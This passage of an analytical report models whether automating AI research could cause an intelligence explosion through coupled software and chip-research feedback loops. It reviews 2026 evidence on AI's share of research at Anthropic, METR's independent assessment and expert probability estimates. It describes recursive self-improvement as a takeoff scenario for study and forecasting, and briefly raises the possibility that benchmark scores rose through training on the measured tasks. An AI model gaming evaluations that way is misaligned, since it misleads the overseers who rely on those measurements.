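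Suppose the pessimistic specification is right in its strictest form. Software research then advances only as fast as the supply of experiments, and better software does not make a useful experiment cheaper. With constant spending on chips, the supply of experiments grows at g_H, the growth rate of chip quality. Reading r_S as the return to experiments, the steady-path equations become:

g_S = r_S × g_H

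g_H = f_H r_H × (g_S + g_H)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a new threshold:

f_H r_H × (1 + r_S) = 1

In this model, the software loop cannot run on its own at any value of r_S, because it does not produce more experiments. Software still multiplies the hardware loop's gains. With r_S = 1 and r_H = 5, AI has to supply 10% of chip research to reach the threshold, half of what the hardware loop would need alone. Under the simple sum, a fully automated software loop would reach the threshold with no help from chips. With r_S = 0.7 and r_H = 0.5, the left side is 0.85 even under full automation, so there is no explosion, although the simple sum of 1.2 predicts one.

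If better software does make experiments cheaper in proportion, their supply grows at g_S + g_H, and the simple sum returns.

AI could also get more out of each experiment by improving research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Better taste acts like a multiplier on computing. *TasteVal* (2026), a test that compares the taste of AI systems with that of human experts, finds that this multiplier has recently grown about 15% with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, doubling every 4.6 points. In the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, replacing an earlier assumption of about 8 points per doubling with this rate raises from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which taste alone makes progress accelerate. This result depends on an assumption about the parts of taste that the test leaves out, so it is less certain than the precise percentages suggest.

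*TasteVal* also adds taste to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the software loop accelerates if each index point raises research productivity by about 15%. The taste effect is proportional to the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. In a fully automated laboratory that spent 60% of its budget on experiments, taste would contribute about 9% per point. That would be more than half of the 15% needed, but it may overlap with the gains that engineers already report from AI tools.

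Chip research also needs equipment and materials, which limit f_H. If cognitive work makes up 60% of the inputs, for example, f_H equals 0.6 times the share of cognitive work that AI does. At r_H = 5, the hardware loop alone then reaches the threshold when AI does a third of the cognitive work, rather than a fifth. Alongside a fully automated software loop with r_S = 0.8, AI needs to do only about 7% of the cognitive work in chip research. The correction matters far more if r_H is low. With r_S = 0.7 and r_H = 0.5, the joint sum under full cognitive automation falls from 1.2 to exactly 1, the threshold.

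The missing 40% can come back if companies reinvest what AI earns. Suppose spending on laboratories and equipment stays a constant fraction of the economy's output, and f_Y is AI's share of the work that produces that output. Equipment then grows f_Y times as fast as AI labour, and with all cognitive work automated:

f_H = 0.6 + 0.4 × f_Y

When AI does a tenth of the economy's work (f_Y = 0.1), f_H is 0.64, so reinvestment hardly helps. f_H rises to 0.8 when AI does half of the work, and returns to 1 only when AI does all of it, including building the equipment. It could reach 1 sooner if chip companies' own revenue and investment grew as fast as AI labour, but that would require each additional AI worker to earn as much as the last.

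Keeping the share constant at 0.6 also assumes that cognitive and physical inputs can replace each other fairly easily. If the elasticity between them is 0.5 and the stock of equipment is fixed, a sixfold increase in cognitive work lowers its share from 0.6 to 0.2. At r_H = 5, that puts the hardware loop at its own threshold, and further growth in cognitive work pushes it below. If there is also a software loop of strength 0.8, the hardware loop needs to supply only 0.2, and the two together stay above the threshold until cognitive work has grown 36-fold. During that time, better simulations or more laboratories could loosen the constraint. The joint condition is most useful in cases like this, where both loops are weakening but together stay above the threshold longer than either would alone.

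### How many researchers can work at once

The exponent λ in the growth equation already accounts for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel, but the equation still allows arbitrarily fast progress with enough researchers. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to cut a robot factory's production costs. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably over several rounds.

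He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at one time. Better tools raise the ceiling. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar for AI research. The effective research input is the smaller of the raw input and the ceiling.

There are at least two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. Training runs and experiments contain long chains of computation in which each step needs the previous step's result, so more chips allow more experiments but do not finish any one of them sooner. AI researchers also have to divide the work, learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating effort.

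Suppose a field's ceiling rises by p% when AI labour rises by 1%. If the ceiling is the tighter limit and research is fully automated, research input grows at p times the growth rate of AI labour, so p replaces f in the joint condition, which becomes p_S r_S + p_H r_H > 1. The last column of the table below follows from this algebra and is not Trammell's own result.

| How fast the ceiling rises | One loop, according to Trammell | Software and hardware loops together |
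|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | The conventional result holds | The simple sum holds |
| Slower than research input, but faster than the technological frontier | Growth explodes, but more slowly | Both terms shrink, so a sum just above 1 can fall below it |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster but does not keep accelerating | Growth accelerates if gains in either technology raise both ceilings |

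With r_S = 0.7 and r_H = 0.5, the sum falls from 1.2 to 0.96, below the threshold of 1, if ceilings rise 0.8% for every 1% increase in AI labour. Two loops that cross the threshold only together have little margin, so a constraint that would merely slow a strong single loop can push them below it.

The bottom row includes the case where software research is at its ceiling and would grow at a constant rate alone, so p_S r_S is exactly 1. If better chips also raise that ceiling, any contribution from the hardware loop raises the sum of the two loops' strengths above 1 and progress accelerates. If the software ceiling depends only on software tools, the two strengths no longer add, because better chips supply extra AI researchers that the field can't use. Software then continues at its constant rate, the hardware loop amplifies that rate without making it accelerate, and an explosion requires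 the hardware loop to pass the threshold alone.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on the kind of chip. A chip that runs each operation faster shortens a chain of dependent computations, but one that offers more computing per dollar by running more operations at the same time does not. The measure of hardware quality used in estimates of r_H counts both improvements equally, so r_H could be high while the software ceiling hardly moves.

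Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, despite the ceiling. He notes that AI instances can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training, which could raise the ceiling sharply, though only once. AI systems could also speed up research without growing in number, since each instance might become a better researcher and developers could build teams whose members think less alike than today's copies do.

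Almost nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. One proposal is to give ever larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and record how far they get in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the ceiling rises. Until someone does this, historical estimates of r can rule out an explosion more convincingly than they can establish one, because a low r would prevent an explosion with or without a ceiling.

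### What a delay does to the threshold

Better software usually reaches the research workforce only after the company has trained a new model, and better chips only after factories have made them. Burtsev includes such a delay in a general model of AI research. He defines a reproduction number, R_AI, by analogy with the number of people one infected person infects. R_AI is the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in capability, counting only the part that survives testing and integration and reaches the next system, divided by the rate at which further progress is getting harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

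This threshold does not depend on the delay, because an improvement that returns 1.2 times as large has been amplified whether it took a week or a year. The delay does limit how quickly amplification happens. However much research a company does per day, an improvement grows at a yearly rate of at most ln(R_AI)/τ, where τ is the delay in years. With R_AI = 1.2, the limit is about 73% a year for a three-month delay and 9% for a two-year delay.

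When several research groups learn from each other, Burtsev's threshold applies to the whole network. If an improvement in either of two groups leads to a further improvement 0.6 times as large in that group and 0.5 times as large in the other, each group is below the threshold alone, but an improvement that both share comes back 1.1 times as large. Burtsev's groups are laboratories, firms or countries, but the mathematics also applies to software research and chip research.

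He states the network result for systems without delays. A short calculation extends it to two loops with different ones. Let s = f_S r_S and h = f_H r_H be the strengths of the loops, and τ_S and τ_H their delays. When research itself is so fast that only the delays matter, the growth rate of AI labour itself grows at the rate μ that solves:

s × e^(−μτ_S) + h × e^(−μτ_H) = 1

At μ = 0 this reduces to s + h = 1, so unequal delays do not change the joint threshold. Above the threshold, how fast progress accelerates depends heavily on which loop is stronger. The table compares a software delay of three months, roughly the time it takes to train a leading model, with a round figure of two years for chips.

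| Software loop (s) | Hardware loop (h) | Sum | Years for the growth rate to double, both delays 3 months | Years for the growth rate to double, hardware delay 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

The last two systems have the same sum and are equally explosive in the simple model. With realistic delays, the one that relies more on chips takes more than 50% longer to double its growth rate. These are the shortest times the delays allow, since research also takes time. As Ord's objection implies, growth never becomes infinite in finite time if the delays stay fixed.

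Crossing the threshold may also be hard to notice because amplification starts from zero there and rises smoothly. Burtsev warns that a system just above 1 can therefore look like ordinary fast progress. A system below 1 can also gain a good deal from feedback. In his illustrative scenarios, human-level AI arrives after 24 years without feedback, and a much more advanced system after 96. Feedback that never crosses the threshold shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. He chose the parameters to show the range of behaviour, so the years are not forecasts.

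### Whether better chips arrive in time

Forethought estimates that the main software delay, training a new leading model, is about three months. The delay is shorter for improvements that keep the same base model, such as fine-tuning. Improvements in chip technology take longer, because factories need months to integrate a new process and then many months to produce a useful number of chips. Building new factories, which is part of the chip-production loop, takes years.

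Some kinds of chip research take effect faster than others. Factories can often start printing a new design from a company like Nvidia without changing their equipment. Improvements to ASML's machines take effect only after the machines are built and installed, and discoveries in materials science can take much longer still. Forethought expects AI developers to start with the quickest kinds of improvement and move to slower ones as the quick ones run out. This departs from the assumption that each field receives a constant share of AI labour, because chip research would receive a rising share as software became harder to improve. Its input would therefore grow faster than AI labour for a while.

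If the software loop cannot sustain acceleration alone, its burst of progress may end before better chips arrive. In Forethought's run at r = 0.7, software becomes about 30 times better within a year, by which time a doubling takes a little over four months. After 18 months, a doubling takes about six months, roughly the pace of software progress before automation. Chips designed by AI that reach data centres only then would be too late to prolong the burst.

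Better chips can start another burst. The AI workforce stays as large as the first burst made it, and it has been working on chips throughout. With f_H = 0.5, a 30-fold larger AI workforce raises research input for chips about 5.5-fold. With f_H = 0.1 it raises input by only 40%, so a software burst does little for chips if people still do most of the chip research. In Forethought's version of this path, the bumpy scenario, software improves about 1,000-fold and slows, and slower explosions that also involve chips follow later. In its gradual scenario, software and chip technology together are not enough, and progress accelerates only after robots build chip factories.

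If the software loop is above the threshold by itself, the software explosion can run for several cycles before new hardware arrives. Forethought expects this order even if AI automates both kinds of research on the same day. Hardware then adds speed, as the second row of the table above shows, and lets progress continue after software reaches its limits. In the rapid scenario, software advances by at least six orders of magnitude within months and shortens the delays in chipmaking so much that progress never visibly slows. Trammell's factory example is a reason for caution about that step, because better technology can shorten a sequence of tests, but engineers first have to develop that technology under the old delays.

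The strict experiment bottleneck reverses the order, because software research then has to wait for computing power and the chip delay determines the pace of the whole system from the start.

A shortage of physical computing capacity can also delay systems that software research has already made possible. Burtsev gives an example where the more advanced system needs 100 times as much effective computing as the human-level one, and available computing grows about 25% a year. If the world has eight times the computing needed for human-level AI when the software for it is ready, capacity delays neither system. Having twice the amount needed delays only the more advanced system, and having three quarters of it delays both. In his model, the shortage does not change the reproduction number at a given capability. However, more computing could raise that number by strengthening the research gain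 or letting more of each improvement reach the next system, and it could speed up amplification by shortening development cycles.

### Which assumptions move the threshold

A constraint changes the threshold if it alters how fast research input grows as AI labour grows. If it only reduces or delays that input by a fixed amount, it changes when the explosion happens. For example, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) considers a company that diverts part of its AI workforce from research to work such as safety and oversight. Diverting a constant 90% would delay the explosion, by a factor of ten if λ = 1, but it would still happen. Diverting a share that rises with capability can prevent it. At the paper's central estimate for a single loop, diverting 47% at ten times today's capability and 85% at a thousand times would turn the explosion into steady exponential growth.

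For two coupled loops, the same argument applies with J in place of r, if the company diverts the same share from both fields and capability grows in proportion to AI labour. At J = 1.2, the required share is only 32% at ten times today's level and 68% at a thousand times. At J = 6, the shares are 85% and 99.7%. Customers who pay for AI could also draw labour away from research if their demand grew faster than the supply.

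The table sorts the other assumptions by the same test.

| Departure from the simple sum | Whether it changes the threshold | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| AI and human tasks are complements | Yes, unless the human-only share shrinks fast enough | Later, even if the threshold holds |
| Experiments limit software research | Yes, unless software makes experiments cheaper | Later, because software waits for chips |
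| Chip research needs physical inputs | Yes, until reinvestment makes them grow as fast as AI labour | Later |
| Some parallel work is wasted at a constant rate (λ below 1) | No, for a given r | Later |
| A ceiling limits parallel work | Yes, if the ceiling rises more slowly than AI labour | Later |
| Improvements arrive after a fixed delay | No | Later, and growth never becomes infinite |
| Physical computing limits deployment | Not directly | Later |

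A delay that doesn't change the threshold can still keep the system from crossing it if returns to research fall as a technology matures. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.8 when its burst begins and the hardware loop adds 0.4. If new chips arrived at once, the combined strength of 1.2 would be above the threshold. If they arrive two years later, software may have used up its easier improvements and dropped to 0.5, and the total of 0.9 would be too low. A new model architecture could restore the lost strength, which is why Burtsev treats such limits as belonging to one research paradigm.

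## Observation: how much software and chip research AI does today

The joint condition depends on the automated shares of software and chip research, f_S and f_H, as well as on the returns to research. In 2026, AI companies published many figures on how much of their own research AI does, and an outside organisation spent 11 weeks examining one company. Almost all of this evidence concerns software. None of the figures is an automated share as the growth models define it, but we can use them to estimate f_S roughly, and from that how much chip research AI would have to do for the two loops together to reach the threshold.

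### What AI companies report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most on this. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In March 2026, the company asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and the median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

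Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between a poor baseline and the best achievable result, using about $18,000 of computing. Two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and scoring rules, and the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

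Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude model, as judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

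In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads". The company put this share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

OpenAI has published less of this kind. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI's claim of "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, which is a plan, not a measurement. OpenAI also says that the share of its research computing used to run coding systems grew 100-fold in six months. This is more useful, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting share, so the increase could have been from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.5% to 50%.

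### Why these figures are not f

The automated share measures how strongly research input responds to AI labour, whereas the share of code that Claude writes covers only one research task. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has examined what the eightfold rise in code implies for research productivity. If the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck and engineers spent half their time coding, making coding instantaneous would only double their output. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken seven eighths of their time, unless they now write code that they would previously have skipped.

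Some of the extra code seems to be of that kind. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic also reports that reviewing code has become a bottleneck.

The 26% figure is closer to a share of research, but it could overestimate or underestimate f_S. It could be too high because a project that Claude leads may still spend most of its time waiting for experiments, in which case extra AI labour adds little. But the other 74% of the work also uses AI, and more AI labour could speed it up considerably, so the figure could also be too low.

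Two other measurements would come closer. One compares the gain in research output with the growth in AI labour. If AI labour grows 100-fold and research input rises fourfold as a result, f_S is about 0.3. If the same gain takes only a tenfold increase in AI labour, f_S is about 0.6. A time-saving figure alone, such as the fourfold gain, therefore can't determine f_S. The calculation also attributes the whole gain to growth in AI labour, although some of it may come from AI taking over new tasks.

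The other measure is the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems, which equals f_S if a company divides its budget efficiently. AI companies don't publish this share, but they could calculate it from their accounts.

Reported time savings are also unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. An influential 2025 study, mentioned by Cunningham and colleagues, found that AI reduced engineering productivity, while technical workers surveyed in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The size of the change remains uncertain, although its direction is clear.

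### Estimating the strength of the software loop

Cunningham and colleagues made the most careful attempt to estimate a loop's strength from such figures. Their calibration puts the software loop's strength at about 0.59. The strength would reach 1 if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by about 15% instead of 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the strength to reach 1, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

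The calibration uses a return to research of 1, which depends on how fast research effort has grown. It measures the growth of effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold, so the calibration assumes that total effort tripled, as efficiency did. The spending shares are unknown, but they hardly affect the estimate when all inputs grow at similar rates.

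That changes once companies run large numbers of AI researchers. Suppose 5% of research spending goes to running AI, and this input grows 100-fold in six months, as its share of computing did at OpenAI. Research effort then grows about 4.5-fold a year. If efficiency still only triples each year, the return to research falls to 0.73 and the effect needed per point rises from 15% to 21%. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out, partly because their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before the growth began.

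The 9% comes from spreading the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Around February 2025, estimates of the gain from AI were not conclusively above zero. The survey asked about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the match between gain and points is only approximate.

Two further adjustments have opposite effects. An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 20%, for example, the last eight must have raised it 3.3-fold, or 15% per point, which is the threshold. But staff time is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their output raises total effort only 1.6-fold,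 or about 3% per point, and the strength of the loop falls to 0.19.

They also expect temporary spurts, because AI will improve some parts of model training much more than others. If training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that step can't take the total gain past 2 times. A loop could therefore start above the threshold and then stall because of the step that AI doesn't improve. They think AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

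In a note about the paper, METR researchers who co-wrote it call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. For them, the most uncertain link is the one from capability to faster algorithmic progress. The paper asks AI companies to publish three kinds of data:

- The growth of algorithmic efficiency, which outsiders can't estimate well because they don't know how much computing recent models took to train.
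- The division of research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems. One estimate is that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.
- Direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI systems produce.

The best evidence on capability would come from a randomised trial that gives some researchers a more capable model. To find out whether experiments limit research, companies could randomly vary how much labour and computing teams get, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

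### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some of what Cunningham and colleagues asked for, though Anthropic withheld much of it from the public. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team reviewed internal scores for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

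The main result comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes played a larger role in late 2025.

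Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to the Indian Express, staff who used the strongest internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, about double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. Those figures come from informal polls and interviews, so METR's criticism of the earlier survey probably applies to them too.

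Outsiders can't check much of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

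Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports another objection, that Anthropic's progress seems to follow spending on computing, which is growing even faster. METR is confident that training compute did not speed up enough to explain the result, but computing for experiments and for running AI may have. This matters for the joint condition because computing that investors pay for is an outside input and does not strengthen either research loop.

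Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In a review of the risk report, METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is roughly a doubling of pace. Anthropic treated that threshold as reached in its stock market filing of 10 November, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article that relies on reporting by Gizmodo.

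### What a doubled pace implies for the software loop

Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of progress, whereas the explosion threshold concerns whether progress speeds up by itself. A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, in the middle of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and that staff and computing for experiments triple each year. Suppose also that r_S is 1, so that software triples each year without AI labour. The index rises with the logarithm of training compute times software quality. Once growth rates have settled, AI labour doubles the pace of the index if f_S is about 0.63. A pace 2.9 times as fast, the top of METR's range, requires an f_S of only 0.77. In both cases the software loop is below its own threshold.

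However, growth has not had time to settle, and a near-doubling of the pace within a single year is harder to explain. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, progress 1.9 times as fast means that software improved about 31-fold in the year instead of threefold. At r_S = 1, cumulative research must also have grown 31-fold, which takes about 15 times the normal amount of research during the year. If progress was 1.4 times as fast, the lower estimate, software improved about 8.5-fold and the year's research was almost four times the normal amount.

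A 15-fold increase in effective research seems too large, since even the staff's estimates of their productivity average only 12-fold and experiments still require computing power. The lower estimate is easier to believe. If the higher one is right, the returns to software research may be above 1, or the scores may have risen for reasons other than general software gains, such as heavy training on the kinds of task that the index measures. The published evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

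### Chip research

The growth models assume a value for f_H instead of measuring it, and METR's assessment covers only an AI company.

The best-known case of AI in chip design is AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that learns by trial and error where to place blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google has used its layouts in several generations of the chips that train and run its AI models, so a small hardware loop already exists. Other researchers have disputed how much AlphaChip improves on conventional layout software. Even if the improvement is large, we can't infer f_H from it, because placing blocks is one step in chip design, which is itself one part of chip research.

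AI's overall weight in chip research, f_H, depends on how much each part of that research counts. If chip design accounts for a third of spending on chip research, and manufacturing processes and equipment for the rest, then an AI weight of 0.3 in design and zero elsewhere gives an f_H of only 0.1. At r_H = 5, that still contributes 0.5 to the joint sum, half of what the threshold requires.

Design is also the part of chip research that AI seems likely to speed up first. Engineers can check a layout or a circuit description in software, which makes the work similar to the well-specified tasks on which Claude does best. A new manufacturing process needs test production in a factory, which faster AI can't shorten. Much of chip design could therefore be automated while f_H stays low for some time. The most direct way to measure f_H would be to find the share of its research budget that each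 chip designer, manufacturer and equipment maker spends on running AI, and weight each company by its share of the total budget.

### Which pairs of shares reach the threshold

At r_S = 1 and r_H = 5, the joint sum equals 1 when f_H = (1 − f_S)/5. The table applies this formula to different readings of the software evidence, using f_S as the strength of the software loop. The last column assumes that cognitive work makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research and that AI can't supply the rest. These are calculations from the model, not published estimates.

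| Reading of the software evidence | f_S | f_H needed | Share of cognitive chip research AI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace 1.1 times as fast, all due to AI | 0.15 | 17% | 28% |
| Fourfold staff gains, with staff a third of research effort | 0.19 | 16% | 27% |
| Pace 1.4 times as fast, all due to AI | 0.41 | 12% | 20% |
| Fourfold staff gains counted in full, as Cunningham and colleagues do | 0.59 | 8% | 14% |
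| Pace twice as fast, all due to AI | 0.63 | 7% | 12% |
| Pace 2.9 times as fast, all due to AI | 0.77 | 5% | 8% |

The rows are not independent, since several use the same growth rates. They also assume that growth has settled, which it has not, and that AI caused all of the acceleration, although METR estimates AI's share at about 80%. Attributing only 80% to AI lowers the f_S for a doubled pace from 0.63 to about 0.58, which barely changes the f_H needed.

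The returns to chip research matter more. At r_H = 2, every figure in the last two columns is 2.5 times as large, so AI would have to do about 70% of the cognitive work in chip research on the weakest reading of the software evidence, and about 20% on the strongest.

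## Expert judgement: probabilities for each loop and for both

The published estimates of r_S are near 1 and those of r_H are well above 1, but they are so uncertain that any forecast also depends on judgement. Davidson and colleagues quantified their judgement in a March 2025 note for Forethought, which predates the 2026 growth model and has mostly different authors. They asked whether, once AI does all the work of improving AI, each step in capability (such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4) will take less time than the last.

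| Loops running | Their view of r | Probability that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | about 65% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | Sum of the two | about 75% |
| All three | Sum of the three | about 90% |

They call the piece a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They put the overall chance of acceleration lower than these probabilities because the probabilities leave out regulation and other human choices that could slow progress.

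The figure for chip production is the highest of the three single loops because robots can build more robots. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many new ones they can build, which already puts r at about 1, and any improvement in robot technology raises r further.

### Whether 75% is coherent

If either loop is above 1 alone, the sum is too, so the probability that the two together cross the threshold is at least 65%, the probability for chip technology alone. It would be exactly 65% if software sufficed only when chip technology also did, and the loops never needed each other. If the loops were independent, both would fall short alone with probability 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5%, so at least one would suffice with probability 82.5%. Cases where the loops cross the threshold only in combination would raise the total further. A figure of 75% therefore means that the two loops tend to succeed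 or fail together.

The three probabilities restrict how often each outcome can occur. The table shows the two extremes that are consistent with them.

| Outcome under full automation | If the loops never need each other | If they need each other as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Each loop suffices alone | 40% | 50% |
| Only software suffices alone | 10% | 0% |
| Only chip technology suffices alone | 25% | 15% |
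| Neither suffices alone, but both together do | 0% | 10% |
| Not even both together suffice | 25% | 25% |

On these figures, the probability that the two loops succeed together when neither would alone is at most 10%. Adding chip technology raises the probability of success from 50% to 75%, and at least 15 of those 25 points are cases where the chip loop would succeed alone. The 10% limit applies only to full automation. While people still do much of the research, both loops are weaker, so the probability that they succeed only together could be higher.

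The estimates imply a fairly strong correlation between the two loops. The software loop is enough on its own in at most 29% of cases where the chip loop is not, and in at least 62% of cases where the chip loop is. If the uncertainty about each r follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two r values must be at least about 0.5.

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons for correlation. The first is that extra computing may not make AI more intelligent, which would weaken both chip loops but have little bearing on software. The second is that extra intelligence may not help research, perhaps because people are already close to non-cognitive bottlenecks in many fields, which would weaken all the loops. The second reason therefore has to account for most of the link between software and chips. If the loops are otherwise independent, the chance that extra intelligence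 barely speeds up research of any kind would have to be between 19% and 25% to produce the 75%. That range is reasonable, so the 75% is coherent, though the note contains no evidence for a correlation of this particular size.

The two loops may also be less likely to fail together, because the best-known threat to the software loop is a shortage of computing for experiments, which better chips would relieve. If the software loop falls short for that reason, the chip loop may still work, so the joint probability should be somewhat higher than 75%.

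The 65% for chip technology is harder to explain than the 75%. Davidson and colleagues' central estimate of r_H is about 4. If a bell curve on a log scale, centred on 4, left a 35% chance of a value below 1, it would also give r_H a one-in-six chance of exceeding roughly 145. That is implausible, so most of the 35% must reflect doubt about whether the historical record applies to AI research on chips. One source of doubt is that some experts say chips are approaching the limits of the current paradigm. Davidson and colleagues lowered their estimate in response but still thought r_H was likely to be comfortably above 1.

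### Forecasters who expect software to decide

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes three views on the speed of AI progress. Some forecasters expect rapid takeoff, in which AI research speeds itself up and compresses years of progress into weeks or months, possibly inside AI companies before the technology spreads through the economy. Others expect dramatic but continuous and observable gains. A third group thinks basic constraints will limit the pace however much AI contributes to research. Only the first view depends on the software loop being strong on its own, because new chips could hardly arrive within weeks.

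In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that preliminary evidence suggests software advances alone could cause an explosion, by which they mean progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Some of that evidence is mixed or indirect, and they give no probability. Their definition is a stricter test than the threshold, since a system just above the threshold may take many years to speed up noticeably.

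They focus on software because AI systems are improving quickly at AI research and because better software takes effect much sooner than better hardware. They say only that AI-driven hardware improvements could make an explosion "all the more likely", and they mention AI's help with chip design and the possibility of robots automating chip production.

Hardware matters more to their argument than this suggests. They cite the 2026 innovation-network paper, which considers automated research on both software and chips, as evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. In that paper's calibration, software research alone reaches the threshold only at about 100% automation, which leaves no room for tasks that people must keep doing. The result therefore better supports a joint explosion than one driven by software alone.

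The paper's main quantitative evidence is Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three fields of AI research, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes an average λ of 1.40, meaning that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Growth models usually cap λ at 1, and with that value and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. Davidson and Eth, who wrote much of Forethought's work on these loops, are co-authors, so the paper is not independent support for Forethought's probabilities.

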